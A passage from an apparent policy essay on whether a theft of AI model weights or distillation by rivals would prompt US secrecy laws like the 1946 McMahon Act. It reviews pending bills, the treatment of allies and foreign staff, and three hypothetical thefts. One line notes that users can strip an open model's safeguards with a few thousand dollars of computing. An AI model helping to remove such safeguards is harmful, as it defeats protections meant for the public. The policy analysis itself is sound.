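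The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Huizenga's bill without objection. Critics described by 何 thought it relied too heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service, which are private contracts that the company can rewrite whenever it likes. They also objected that the government could publish a list of offenders based on AI companies' claims, without independent proof. This worry is reasonable because the Act would penalise those companies' competitors. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill on 15 November.

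In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on the subject. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) used it as one source for a report published with the China committee on 20 November. The report says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. The advisory has no legal force, and no statute has followed it.

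Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has also written letters about stolen model weights. The letters do not prove that a theft took place, and they have not led to a law either.

### Bills that Congress could tighten

The 1946 redraft could be quick only because a bill was already in committee. The closest recent parallel concerns chips. On 29 October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive. Megaspeed already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

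Several bills on chip exports were pending in Congress. Within weeks, members of both parties circulated revised versions, hoping to add them to the annual defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). One would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them. On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia.

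This supports the third premise, since news of a suspected agent gave members of Congress a reason to strengthen bills they already had. But the restrictions targeted China and its suppliers, and Congress had not passed them by 1 December. The defence bill had also moved slowly. The House passed it on 22 July, eight days after a Senate vote to begin debate failed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

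The pending bills on AI models mostly deal with safety and would create no secrets:

- The FRONTIER Act, which its Democratic sponsor was rewriting in November, would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits when AI systems help build their successors.
- The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced on 22 October, would have a federal standards agency and the industry write voluntary guidance against distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.
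- A draft that Anthropic has shown to legislators would let a judge stop a model if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October that Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law.

The current wording of these bills is weak evidence of how they would read after a theft. McMahon's bill of December 1945 favoured free scientific exchange, and a Senate committee reversed that principle in four months. A committee could likewise replace a duty to report incidents to the public with a duty to report them secretly to the government.

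Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with this Congress, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next, when Democrats will control both houses. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice, so a suitable bill will probably be available most of the time. Its passage through the Senate is much less certain.

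### Who would get the blame

So far the proposals blame China, and some would involve allies in the response. The House Homeland Security Committee recommends working with allies, and critics of Huizenga's bill want common rules with Britain, Japan, Canada and France. The AI Cyber Defense Act would exclude companies based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, but not companies from allied countries.

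Foreign-born employees are in a weaker position. Ding was the kind of insider a politician would cite when calling for restrictions on foreign staff. At a House hearing on Chinese espionage in June 2026, some witnesses warned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). The suspicion that fell on Fuchs's innocent colleagues shows why the warning was necessary.

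American AI companies could not easily do without foreign nationals, who make up a substantial part of the workforce in key technical fields, according to Just Security. The problem has a precedent, since the Manhattan Project also depended on foreigners, including Fermi, Bethe and Szilard. But the wartime employer was the Army, which could post a suspected chemist to rural Canada. AI researchers work for companies, and those who dislike new restrictions can resign and join a competitor in London or Beijing.

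AI companies could adopt milder measures than exclusion. Universities and defence contractors already use plans to log who sees controlled technology, screen staff and limit access to what each person needs. Congress could apply such rules to all AI company staff regardless of nationality, as in 1946, when the House added FBI checks for everyone with access to Restricted Data.

Allies could also lose access without anyone blaming them, as Britain did in June 2026. Limits on allies therefore do not require the fourth premise, though they would last longer if it held.

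### What a new law could still protect

A secrecy law could not recover stolen weights. It could protect only later models and the knowledge needed to build them, just as the McMahon Act came too late to protect the secrets of the plutonium bomb but could still protect those of the hydrogen bomb.

This kind of protection suits weights, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers, but not the methods behind them. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain that these methods are found in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and can leak in a conversation. They list 44 ways to obtain the methods. The experts they consulted thought that even unsophisticated adversaries could realistically exploit people and poor procedures.

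These methods are worth stealing because, according to the study, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Protecting them against the most capable governments might require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. These measures would recreate many of the conditions of wartime Los Alamos inside companies that compete for staff. The study does not address whether they would be worthwhile.

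Private ownership makes a law like the 1946 act harder to write. Congress could treat atomic information as a government possession because the government owned the laboratories and was about to own nearly all the material. The leading AI models belong to companies that sell access to them around the world. Restricting what these companies do with their own work would raise the question of compensation, as it did with centrifuges in 1964, and their claims could be very large. But the companies already keep their best weights and many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so a narrow law against releasing them might change little of what they do.

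The most serious objection to a secrecy law is that models anyone can download are not far behind the ones it would protect. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September 2026 an American developer tested a new model from Zhipu, a blacklisted Chinese company. The model could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Users can remove such a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

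The committee concludes that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Its example implies a gap of about five months, so the change is smaller than the wording suggests. Either gap is much shorter than the three years between the first American and Soviet hydrogen bombs. If rivals reach the same capability within half a year, a law that takes months to pass would do little to protect any one model. Supporters of such a law can answer that a permanent lead of five months might still matter in a crisis, and that distillation may be helping to keep the gap small.

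China could make American secrecy more effective by adopting restrictions of its own. The committee says Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, the rest of the world would no longer get a nearly equivalent model for free a few months after each American release, though people would keep the Chinese models they had already downloaded. American allies could then lose access to the best models of both countries.

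### Three hypothetical thefts

The three cases below are exercises in reasoning, not forecasts. They assume that the law and the industry remain roughly as they were at the start of December 2026.

| | An insider copies weights | A rival distils a model | Weights leak from an allied testing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it become known? | Probably, perhaps months later | Often, but proof is difficult | Probably, to the allied government first |
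| Would existing law look weak? | Not for punishing the thief | Yes | Yes, if the culprit is out of American reach |
| Is there a bill to tighten? | Bills on AI safety could take security rules | Huizenga's sanctions bill | Perhaps, but officials could act without one |
| Who would get the blame? | Foreign-born staff | China, and perhaps foreign customers | The ally |
| What could still be enclosed? | Later weights | Access to the model | Later models, by not sharing them |

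In the first case, an engineer at an American company copies the weights of its best model and takes them to a company in China. Prosecutors could use the same law as in the Ding case, if they could catch the engineer. Congress would ask how one person had copied the weights, so it would probably look at vetting, monitoring and server security. A law that made AI research secret from its creation would not stop an employee who was already willing to break the law.

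The engineer's nationality might affect the response more than anything else about the case. If the engineer had come from China, members of Congress would have an obvious reason to propose limits on foreign staff. Those limits could easily apply to British and Canadian researchers too, as the June order did. If the engineer were American-born and had acted for money, they would have more reason to require checks on everyone.

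In the second case, a Chinese company uses thousands of false accounts to question an American model and trains its own model on the answers. The law has a gap here and a bill already exists, so legislation is more likely than after an insider theft. It would probably not be a secrecy law, because companies sell a model's answers to the public and Congress could not make those answers secret without ending the business. Sanctions on the rival and identity checks on customers would fit the problem better.

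These checks could still hurt allies. If the false accounts appeared to come from Britain or Singapore, an American official might decide that no foreign customer was safe. That would bring back a general restriction on foreigners, which would raise the same objections as in June. Companies would fight it hard because they would lose paying customers while the rival looked for accounts inside the United States.

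The third case is closest to that of Fuchs. Suppose an American company gives a copy of its model's weights to an allied government's testing institute, and an employee there passes them to a hostile state. The allied government might well find out first and would have to decide how much to tell Washington. It could prosecute under its own law, such as Britain's National Security Act 2023, which covers people who obtain or disclose trade secrets for a foreign power. American prosecutors might never get the culprit into an American court.

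Of the three, this theft would be the most likely to end sharing with an ally and the least likely to need an act of Congress. Companies give models to testing institutes voluntarily, so the White House could ask them to stop, as it reportedly did in September 2026 when it wanted American testers to go first. Sharing might continue if testers used models only on the company's own computers and never held the weights. No equivalent safeguard existed for a physicist who knew the design of a bomb.

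How long the ally stayed shut out would depend partly on whether it knew what to fix. The 1951 amendment to the McMahon Act required an ally to have adequate security standards, which gave Britain something to work towards. The September request had no such published conditions.
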